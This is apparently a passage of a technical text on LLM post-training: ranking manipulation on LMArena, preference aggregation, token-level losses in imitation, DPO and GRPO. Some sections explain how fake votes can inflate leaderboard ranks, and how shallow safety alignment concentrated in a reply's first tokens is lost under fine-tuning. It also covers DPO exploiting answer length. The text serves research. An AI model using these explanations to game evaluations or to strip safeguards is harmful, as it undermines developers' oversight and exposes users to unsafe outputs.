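One defence is to give less weight to wins by models that do badly overall. Nauru has used a similar variant of Borda count in elections, and manipulation seems to work less well there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary version. On the LMArena data, this defence cut the largest rise due to nomination from 15 places to 8, although the average rise increased from 2.74 to 2.81. Grouping prompts by topic or language and weighting the groups equally could limit strategic prompting.

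Fleisig and colleagues did not test any of this on a live site. The largest rises from voting and prompting required up to 10,000 fake entries, about 10% of the data, and strategic voters must also work out which anonymous model wrote each response. The number of fake votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, and LMArena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes. Smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have only about as many votes as the test data.

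### Remedies and their costs

The two replies to the support question show how the main alternatives differ. The table gives each group 0 for its less preferred reply and ignores the KL penalty.

| Method | How often customers get A | Utility, 60% group | Utility, 40% group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Always | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Nash learning | Always | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Preference matching | 57% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
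| Max–min | 67% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Highest average utility | Never | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Personalisation | If they prefer it | 3 | 6 | 4.2 |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences, and proposes maximising the utility of the worst-off group instead. This protects minorities but lowers average utility, by 0.4 units in this case. It also requires the developer to identify the groups and compare their utilities on one scale. A small group that dislikes almost every response could determine the policy for everyone.

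Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than pooling, but it does not do better every time. In this example the two give the same answer, because A wins 57% of comparisons. With the five people and three colours, Nash learning picks blue, as the majority would. When majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it chooses among the three at random. The developer gives up a score that people can inspect, and users may get different answers to the same question. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) adds that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not subgroups. The paper studies methods that protect many overlapping groups at once by varying the answers according to information such as a customer's saved settings.

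Distributional reward models show where people disagree, but not who disagrees or which side should prevail. Scoring by the worst percentile gives any sizeable group something close to a veto. That suits responses to jailbreak attempts, but it would probably make answers to political or artistic questions blander.

Personalisation does best in the table because each customer gets the reply they prefer, but it is hard to learn that preference from a few choices. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place each user in a small shared space of tastes, so that a handful of comparisons is enough to locate a new user. They also warn that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Some decisions, such as whether to explain how to make a weapon, cannot vary by user.

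A developer can also collect better data. Asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal the full mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time a rater takes to choose is also a rough sign of how strongly they feel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that parts of this work are still at the preprint stage and not settled practice.

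### Pooling as majority rule

Defenders of pooling can reply that A should win because more customers want it. The argument for B assumes that one group's 6 units outweigh another group's 3, but that comparison is less reliable than it seems. A Bradley–Terry model sets the unit of utility by how consistently someone chooses, so people who click carelessly seem to have weak preferences even if they care a great deal. If developers asked people directly how strongly they felt, some could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

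RLHF also has a formal defence. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks why RLHF works so well if it breaks so many rules of fair voting, and shows that under mild assumptions it does respect pairwise majorities. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the key condition is that one evaluator labels each comparison. The "majority" on each pair is then a single person's verdict, so the result is a weak guarantee about what most users want. The same paper notes that, with general preferences, circular majorities become almost certain as the number of raters grows, and no single score can agree with every majority in a cycle.

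Majority rule is a good defence of the choice between A and B, but it cannot justify choosing red. It also works better for elections than for assistants. A voter who loses one election may win the next, while the 40% who need step-by-step instructions would get the unexplained command every time. Unlike a voting public, the company can have its assistant ask customers how much detail they want. Once the answer is in the prompt and the training data includes such prompts, the reward model can score the same response differently for the two groups.

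## Token-by-token losses in imitation and preference training

Before developers train a model on preferences, they usually train it to imitate example answers one token at a time. Lambert calls this a per-token update and contrasts it with RLHF, which adjusts whole responses. DPO has features of both, because people compare whole responses but the loss adds up log-probabilities over tokens. In both imitation training and DPO, the loss can fall while the answers get worse.

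### The cross-entropy loss

Imitation training makes the example answers as probable as possible. As in pretraining, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise, called cross-entropy. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The example already contains every prefix $y_{<t}$, so a computer can calculate all $T$ terms in parallel without generating any text. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the example's text so far, even if it would have written something different. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the people who wrote the examples.

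Real models make errors, and the loss does not weight those errors by how much they matter. Suppose a 200-token answer from a support assistant includes the words "do not delete this folder". Leaving out "not" reverses the meaning, but that token contributes only one of the 200 terms in the loss.

Two models might differ at just two tokens of this answer. The first gives "not" a probability of 50% and "folder" 90%. The second gives "not" 95% and "folder" 45%, because it often writes "directory" instead. The two tokens add $-\ln(0.50 \times 0.90) = 0.80$ to the first model's loss and $-\ln(0.95 \times 0.45) = 0.85$ to the second's. Training therefore favours the first model, even though it leaves out "not" half the time and the second model mostly just substitutes a harmless synonym.

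### Small errors in long answers

If a model gets 99.9% of tokens right, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one, it writes an error-free 1,000-token answer with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37% of the time. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the figure is 90%.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no mistake falls to one half. With accuracy $p$ per step, the answer is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Gaining less than one percentage point of accuracy per step therefore lets the model complete a task ten times longer with the same chance of avoiding mistakes.

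Critics of language models, including Yann LeCun, have used this formula to argue that long outputs are bound to go wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (*Beyond Exponential Decay*, 2025) reply that its assumptions are false. They cite a finding by Fang and others that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that errors on the remaining tokens become rarer as context accumulates and seldom affect the meaning. Their paper combines others' results and reports no new experiments.

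Concentrating the errors on a few tokens does not by itself make a long answer more likely to be error-free. If 100 important tokens each have a 1% error rate and the other 900 have no errors, the average error rate is still 0.1% and the chance of an error-free answer is still 37%. That chance rises to about 82% if errors come in groups of five at the same average rate. It also rises if the model corrects itself, or if longer answers contain few additional important tokens.

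The average loss per token can also be a poor guide to which model is better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity, the exponential of that average, tracks performance well on short texts but much less well on long ones. Fang and others made it track performance on long texts by counting only the tokens that depend on distant context. This correction seems to matter only for long texts, since *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found no benefit from it on short chains of reasoning.

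### Exposure bias

Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each token from text that someone else wrote, but in use the model predicts from its own earlier tokens. Once it has written something odd, it has to continue a kind of text that may never have appeared in its training examples. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Arbuzov and colleagues credit Bengio and others with formalising it in 2015.

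The problem appeared earlier in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions. A car that learns from a good driver gets few examples of how to recover from the edge of the road, because good drivers rarely end up there. One remedy is DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on those labels. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a search system. Ranzato and others proposed reinforcement learning for language models in 2015 because it trains a model on its own output.

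Researchers have disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. According to *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), Schmidt questioned its size in open-ended writing in 2019, while Wang and Sennrich linked it to hallucination in machine translation in 2020. In 2022, Arora and others treated it as compounding error in imitation learning and proposed a way to measure it, which *DistillLens* (2026) uses on models that learn from a larger "teacher" model. Let $R(l)$ be the total error over $l$ tokens when the model continues its own text, and $\epsilon(l)$ the error per token it would make without exposure bias. The excess is

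$$\frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}$$

If a model's total error is 10 when it continues good prefixes and 13 when it continues its own, exposure bias adds 30%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared the same two kinds of error in an image-and-text model, and the gap between them grew as answers got longer.

Better next-token prediction does not necessarily close the gap. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tested this on a model that generates streams of financial market messages, measuring how far its output drifted from real data over 500 messages. Training against a critic that scored whole sequences reduced the accumulated drift by 26%, while more next-message training made no detectable difference. The comparison separates the effect of the objective from the effect of extra training, though market messages differ from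 prose.

For chatbots, the best evidence comes from Sinha and colleagues. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

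To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were more accurate after long, error-free histories, but they still lost accuracy when the histories were full of mistakes. Deleting the earlier turns helped, which supports the idea that the errors in the text were causing the new ones.

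Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation. The experiment compared finished models, so it cannot separate the two explanations. It does show that only some language models do worse after exposure to their own errors.

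### One example where many answers are good

Imitation can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. A maths problem may have several good solutions, but a fine-tuning dataset often contains only one. If training repeats that example many times, the loss keeps falling as the model moves probability from the other solutions to the one in the dataset. This matters very little to a deployer who uses a single answer, but it leaves fewer solutions for later reinforcement learning to build on.

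Feng Chen and others reported in 2025 that longer cross-entropy training could lower pass@k on maths problems, which they attributed to overconfidence. A modified loss that limited the model's confidence restored much of the lost performance.

### The path-finding test

Any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so predicting one token at a time does not limit what a model can represent. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that it can limit what a model learns. The paper distinguishes this problem from errors that build up during generation, which a separate program could sometimes catch and undo. If training never produces a good next-token predictor, such a program has no good plan to recover.

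Their test uses a star-shaped graph, with $d$ paths leading from a central point. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one path. It must then write the path from start to goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because the paths don't branch after that. The task is easy if the model works backwards from the goal.

Teacher forcing lets the model predict most of the path without working it out. When the model predicts the third point, the training text has already revealed the second, so the model only has to look up one connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned this shortcut, it can learn to find the path only from predicting the first step. The loss on that one token gives no partial credit for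 getting some of the backward steps right, so the model would have to discover the entire procedure at once.

They trained two versions of GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right path only about one time in $d$, no better than guessing. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

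Two changes to training support this explanation. Models learned the task when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start. Replacing the revealed points with a meaningless token also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models failed to fit even the training data.

### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that the same failure occurs in harder tasks, such as writing a story whose opening depends on its ending. Frydenlund had examined the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024). Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) calls the broader claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited" and presents several ways around the failure that mostly keep ordinary next-token training.

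Models could learn the task on small graphs when Frydenlund hid some of the earlier points, mixed graphs of different sizes, or sometimes set the goal partway along a path. The last two changes leave the Clever Hans shortcut available, so the shortcut cannot fully explain why models fail on the original task. Frydenlund thinks all these changes break the problem into easier versions of itself, from which the model can build up the full procedure. In other tests, models could identify the end of a path but could not trace the path from it, which suggests that the difficulty lies more in following connections than in planning. None of the fixes worked reliably as the graphs grew.

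A later paper by Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, narrows the original claim. Its models memorised a single star graph instead of reading a new one each time. They learned every connection, in both directions, and the complete paths to some of the end points. They could then write the paths to end points whose full paths they had never seen, even when the graph was very large. Their internal representations came to reflect how far apart points were, although nothing in the training directly required this.

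Changing the loss also helps. Multi-token prediction adds terms for later tokens, so the model must predict several tokens ahead from the same prefix. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way but still had them generate one token at a time. On a star graph with two paths, models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they were given, while models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples.

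The next two puzzles were Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and 3-SAT, in which it chooses true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds.

| Tokens predicted at once in training | Countdown accuracy | 3-SAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The benefit depends heavily on the task, with a large gain on 3-SAT and a small one on Countdown. DeepSeek-V3, a large released model, also used multi-token prediction in training. *LightMTP* (2026) warns that the extra terms can make ordinary next-token prediction worse, and tries to reduce this harm by predicting a summary of the model's future internal states. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) instead has the model compute several steps ahead internally before it chooses a token, which improved results on mazes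 and Sudoku.

On new star graphs, a model that finds the path has a lower loss than one that guesses, by $\ln d$ per graph. Cross-entropy therefore ranks the two models correctly, but training fails to reach the better one. For a deployer, the practical result may be the same as if the ranking were wrong, but the remedy is different, because developers can keep the objective and change the examples.

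### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO does have minima that a deployer would reject. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. Each log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens. The reference terms stay fixed, so the loss depends only on the difference between the two sums. It falls whenever that difference grows, even if both answers become less likely.

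| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −50 | −60 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −52 | −92 |
| Loss with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The loss has fallen by more than 90%, yet the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. In a 200-token answer, this drop makes each token only about 5% less likely on average, so the model may just be wording the same advice differently, but the loss would be equally low if the model now gave the opposite advice.

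*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and studies it in a very simple setting, training a model with DPO on one prompt that asks whether it agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also reduced the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

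A model chooses a token by computing an internal vector for the text so far and comparing it with a stored vector for each possible token. In their explanation, DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and what remains can point towards a token with a quite different meaning.

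For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers. The score is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

and it is higher when the model represents the two answers similarly. They trained models on groups of pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the preferred answers lost probability, while simpler measures such as the number of differing words did not predict the effect.

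### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same study tested whether displacement could undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had a model write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, and they marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused fairly often, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. In those pairs, a reward model picked the better refusal.

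DPO lowered the loss as intended, but the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The developers had no competing aim, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a cross-entropy term for the preferred answer also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

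These controlled results show a mismatch, since the model with the lower loss was the one the developers would have rejected. The form of the loss is only part of the cause, because the same loss worked with better-chosen pairs. Developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. The danger is greatest when a developer is trying to refine behaviour the model already has and most pairs contain two similar good answers.

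### Length

Adding up log-probabilities also gives long answers more influence. If training raises the log-probability of every token in a preferred answer by 0.01, the total rises by 4 for a 400-token answer and by 0.5 for a 50-token answer. The same change per token therefore widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers eight times as much when the preferred answer is the longer one. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the model can lower its loss by learning to write longer answers.

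Park and others found in 2024 that DPO exploits length in this way, and that a length penalty could prevent it while keeping the improvements in quality. The sum over tokens is only partly responsible, because raters also prefer long answers. Length affects displacement too. In the pairs that Razin and colleagues found most harmful, the rejected answer was often longer.

Length-normalised variants such as SimPO, which Meng and others proposed in 2024, divide each sum by the number of tokens, so both answers in the example would gain 0.01. But a decisive word then counts for less in a longer answer. The "not" in "do not delete this folder" has a weight of 1/50 in the average for a 50-token answer but only 1/400 for a 400-token one, even though leaving it out does the same damage. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO involve a similar choice about how to weight tokens.

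### Safety training that changes the first few tokens

A model can learn to refuse with very little change to its behaviour. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability, leaving the model as likely as before to complete the answer once it has produced the first token.

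Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found signs that safety training in released models mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also took a fixed set of harmful answers and measured, at each position, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model and its pretrained version. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

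The first few tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the model refuses. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening words more likely.

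Neither of the usual training methods teaches the model to recover once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, so imitation training contains no answers that start badly and then recover. Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening to recover from. This is another case of exposure bias, since the model gets little or no practice continuing from such openings. Its safety therefore depends heavily on how each reply begins, and is less robust than its refusal rate suggests.

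Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an unsafe answer turns into a refusal partway through. This made the model differ from its pretrained version at later positions as well, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, which also affected later parts of the response. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

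A shallow change is also easy to lose when a customer later fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Qi and colleagues therefore propose a loss that protects the early tokens:

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safety-trained model before the new fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss limits change at position $t$. At the start of fine-tuning, each token has the same weight in the update as under cross-entropy. As a token becomes more likely than it was under $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$, its weight falls, and it falls faster where $\beta_t$ is larger. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is 2.7 times as likely as under $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$, its weight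 is 24% of its starting value at $\beta_t = 2$ and 95% at $\beta_t = 0.1$.

They tested the loss on ordinary, harmless fine-tuning tasks. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning task | Harmful answers, cross-entropy | Harmful answers, new loss | Task score, cross-entropy | Task score, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
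| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The two versions differed only in their loss, so the change in token weighting preserved the refusals, though it somewhat reduced maths performance. Gemma's harmful answers barely increased under ordinary cross-entropy, so the new loss had little to prevent in that model. The token weights are also based on the assumption that refusals depend on the first five tokens. A model whose safety training extended to later tokens would need protection at those positions too.

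## Token weights in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also needs a rule for how much each token counts, because the checker or reward model scores a whole response, but the update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. A developer can easily inherit this rule from the training software without noticing.

### One GRPO update

GRPO samples $G$ responses to a prompt and scores them. It gives each response an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

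$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Leaving out the KL penalty, it then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{L_i}{|y_i|}\Big], \qquad L_i = \sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $L_i$ is a sum with one term per token. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Once this ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ when it is negative, the clip function sets the gradient of that token's term to zero.

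Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times. Its two right answers are 300 and 600 tokens long, and its two wrong answers are 100 and 1,000 tokens long. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. At the first update the policy has not changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient is then

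$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Each token of the short wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001, leaving out the shared factor of ¼. If the long answer repeats the same useless check 20 times, training discourages each token of those repetitions only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short answer.

Shen and colleagues derive the gradient of expected reward, which contains no division by response length $|y|$. GRPO adds this division, which changes the objective. If we treat the advantages $A$ as fixed, GRPO raises the average of $A/|y|$ instead of the average of $A$.

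Dividing each answer's reward (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) by its length in tokens can change which policy scores higher. Suppose two policies are each right half the time, and their right answers are 300 tokens long. The Brief policy's wrong answers are 100 tokens long and the Rambling policy's are 1,000. Brief scores $\tfrac12(\tfrac{1}{300} - \tfrac{1}{100}) \approx -0.0033$, while Rambling scores $\tfrac12(\tfrac{1}{300} - \tfrac{1}{1000}) \approx 0.0012$. Training favours Rambling, which is no more accurate and uses over three times as many tokens on average.

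The division has the opposite effect for right answers, because a short right answer gets more weight per token than a long one. Whether responses grow or shrink overall therefore depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

### Three ways to average

*DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each response's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length. They call their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

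The table gives the weight per token for the two wrong answers, again without the factor of ¼. It uses an advantage of −1 throughout, although Dr. GRPO also calculates the advantage differently.

| Divisor | Wrong answer of 100 tokens | Wrong answer of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The response's own length (GRPO) | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Average over all 2,000 tokens in the group (DAPO) | −0.002 | −0.002 |
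| A constant of 2,000 (Dr. GRPO) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

A higher learning rate can make up for smaller weights, so only the comparison within each row matters. DAPO and Dr. GRPO give tokens in the two answers the same weight. They differ between prompts, because DAPO gives each token less weight when the group contains more text. If the responses to a harder problem totalled 20,000 tokens, DAPO would give each token a tenth of the weight it has in this example, while Dr. GRPO would give it the same weight as here.

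Dividing by response length was common before GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five did it, although PPO's formula sums over tokens without dividing. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where software packs text into fixed-size blocks. Averaging over such a block is harmless because it divides by a constant.

Many later methods leave the division out. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven besides Dr. GRPO, including the pass@k method of Walder and Karkhanis.

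### Do wrong answers get longer?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both methods as reward rose, but once reward levelled off, only GRPO's kept growing. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. Results were similar for Llama 3.2 3B after extra pretraining on maths.

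The formula predicts this, but Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by standard deviation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Nohara and colleagues changed only the averaging method. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO's averaging left wrong answers much longer than right ones, and training was unstable. Training with the same averaging was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They attribute the difference to how much response lengths varied. Token weights vary more when lengths do, and in the first ten steps, the standard deviation of lengths for a single prompt was 1.10 times the mean on the first model and 0.45 times on the second.

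Nohara and colleagues also tried a method that samples 16 responses and trains on only the 8 shortest. This was meant to shorten responses, but they grew longer than with no length control. The researchers suggest that leaving out the longest responses also removed the penalty for long wrong ones. Overlong filtering carries a similar risk.

Wrong answers seem to drive the growth in output length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that the model trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the model trained on right answers alone.

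### Effects on accuracy

The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. DAPO's switch to token-level averaging raised its AIME 2024 score from 41 to 42, which could be chance. DAPO credits the switch mainly with improving stability. It reports that under GRPO's averaging, training barely discouraged long responses full of gibberish and repeated words. It also argues that GRPO learns too little from good reasoning in long responses.

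In *λ-GRPO*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with both kinds of averaging. The table gives the models' average scores on eight maths benchmarks.

| Model | Average per response (GRPO) | Average per token (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| 3B | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| 7B | 51.8 | 51.9 |

The two score almost the same. Wang and colleagues then let training adjust how much weight longer responses get, and their method scored 1.0 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO.

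In a much larger experiment at Alibaba, dividing by length did lower scores on three sets of competition problems, though training remained stable. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 maths problems. They compared their basic algorithm, which divides by neither length nor the standard deviation, with a version that added only the division by length.

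Response length may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens and trained for 160 steps, while the Alibaba team allowed up to 32,768 tokens. A higher cap allows much larger differences in weight between responses. The models and training methods also differed, so testing this explanation would require changing only the cap.

### Dividing by the spread of scores

GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes how much different prompts count. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its 0/1 scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. Dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 4.6 when the model solves the prompt 95% or 5% of the time, but only by 2 when it solves the prompt half the time. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

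*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the effect of the division on the whole update. For a simple policy with one parameter per prompt, the average update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO, which includes the division, and to $p(1-p)$ under Dr. GRPO, which omits it. Both methods give the largest update to evenly split prompts, but GRPO favors them less. A prompt solved half the time gets 2.3 times the update of one solved 95% of the time under GRPO, compared with 5.3 times under Dr. GRPO. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO because evenly split prompts carry the most information.

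In large groups, the division replaces the success rate with a different objective, as Thrampoulidis and others had shown earlier. GRPO maximises the average of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

over prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$. Suppose policy A solves one problem 50% of the time and another 99% of the time, and policy B solves them 60% and 95% of the time. B has the higher average success rate, 77.5% against 74.5%. But A scores higher on GRPO's objective, with a total of 4.51 against 4.46, because raising a success rate from 95% to 99% counts for more than raising one from 50% to 60%.

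Some deployers would agree with that ranking. Cutting failures from 5% to 1% may matter more to a bank than a gain on problems that the model still fails 40% of the time. The objective gives the same weight to a gain from 1% to 5% on a hard problem, which may help a model learn things it could barely do before. A deployer who only counts solved problems should prefer Dr. GRPO's objective.

To estimate how much this matters on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that records how often Llama 3.1 8B solved each one in 64 attempts. In large groups, prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. The difference is much smaller with a typical group of eight. In a simulated training run, those prompts got 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it. One reason is that a group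 produces no update in GRPO if its answers are all right or all wrong, and this happens in 66% of groups of eight when the prompt is solved 95% of the time.

That simulation trained 6,000 one-parameter policies, one for each prompt, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. Step size could explain some of this gap, since at the same learning rate GRPO's steps are at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's on every prompt. The policies also shared no parameters, so progress on one prompt could not affect another, whereas in a language model it can help or harm performance on other prompts.

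### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Developers can also discourage excess length by adding a length penalty to the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that this can strengthen a different fault. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

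The penalty shortened responses as intended. It also made the model express more confidence, and the model's accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so GRPO alone did not cause these changes.

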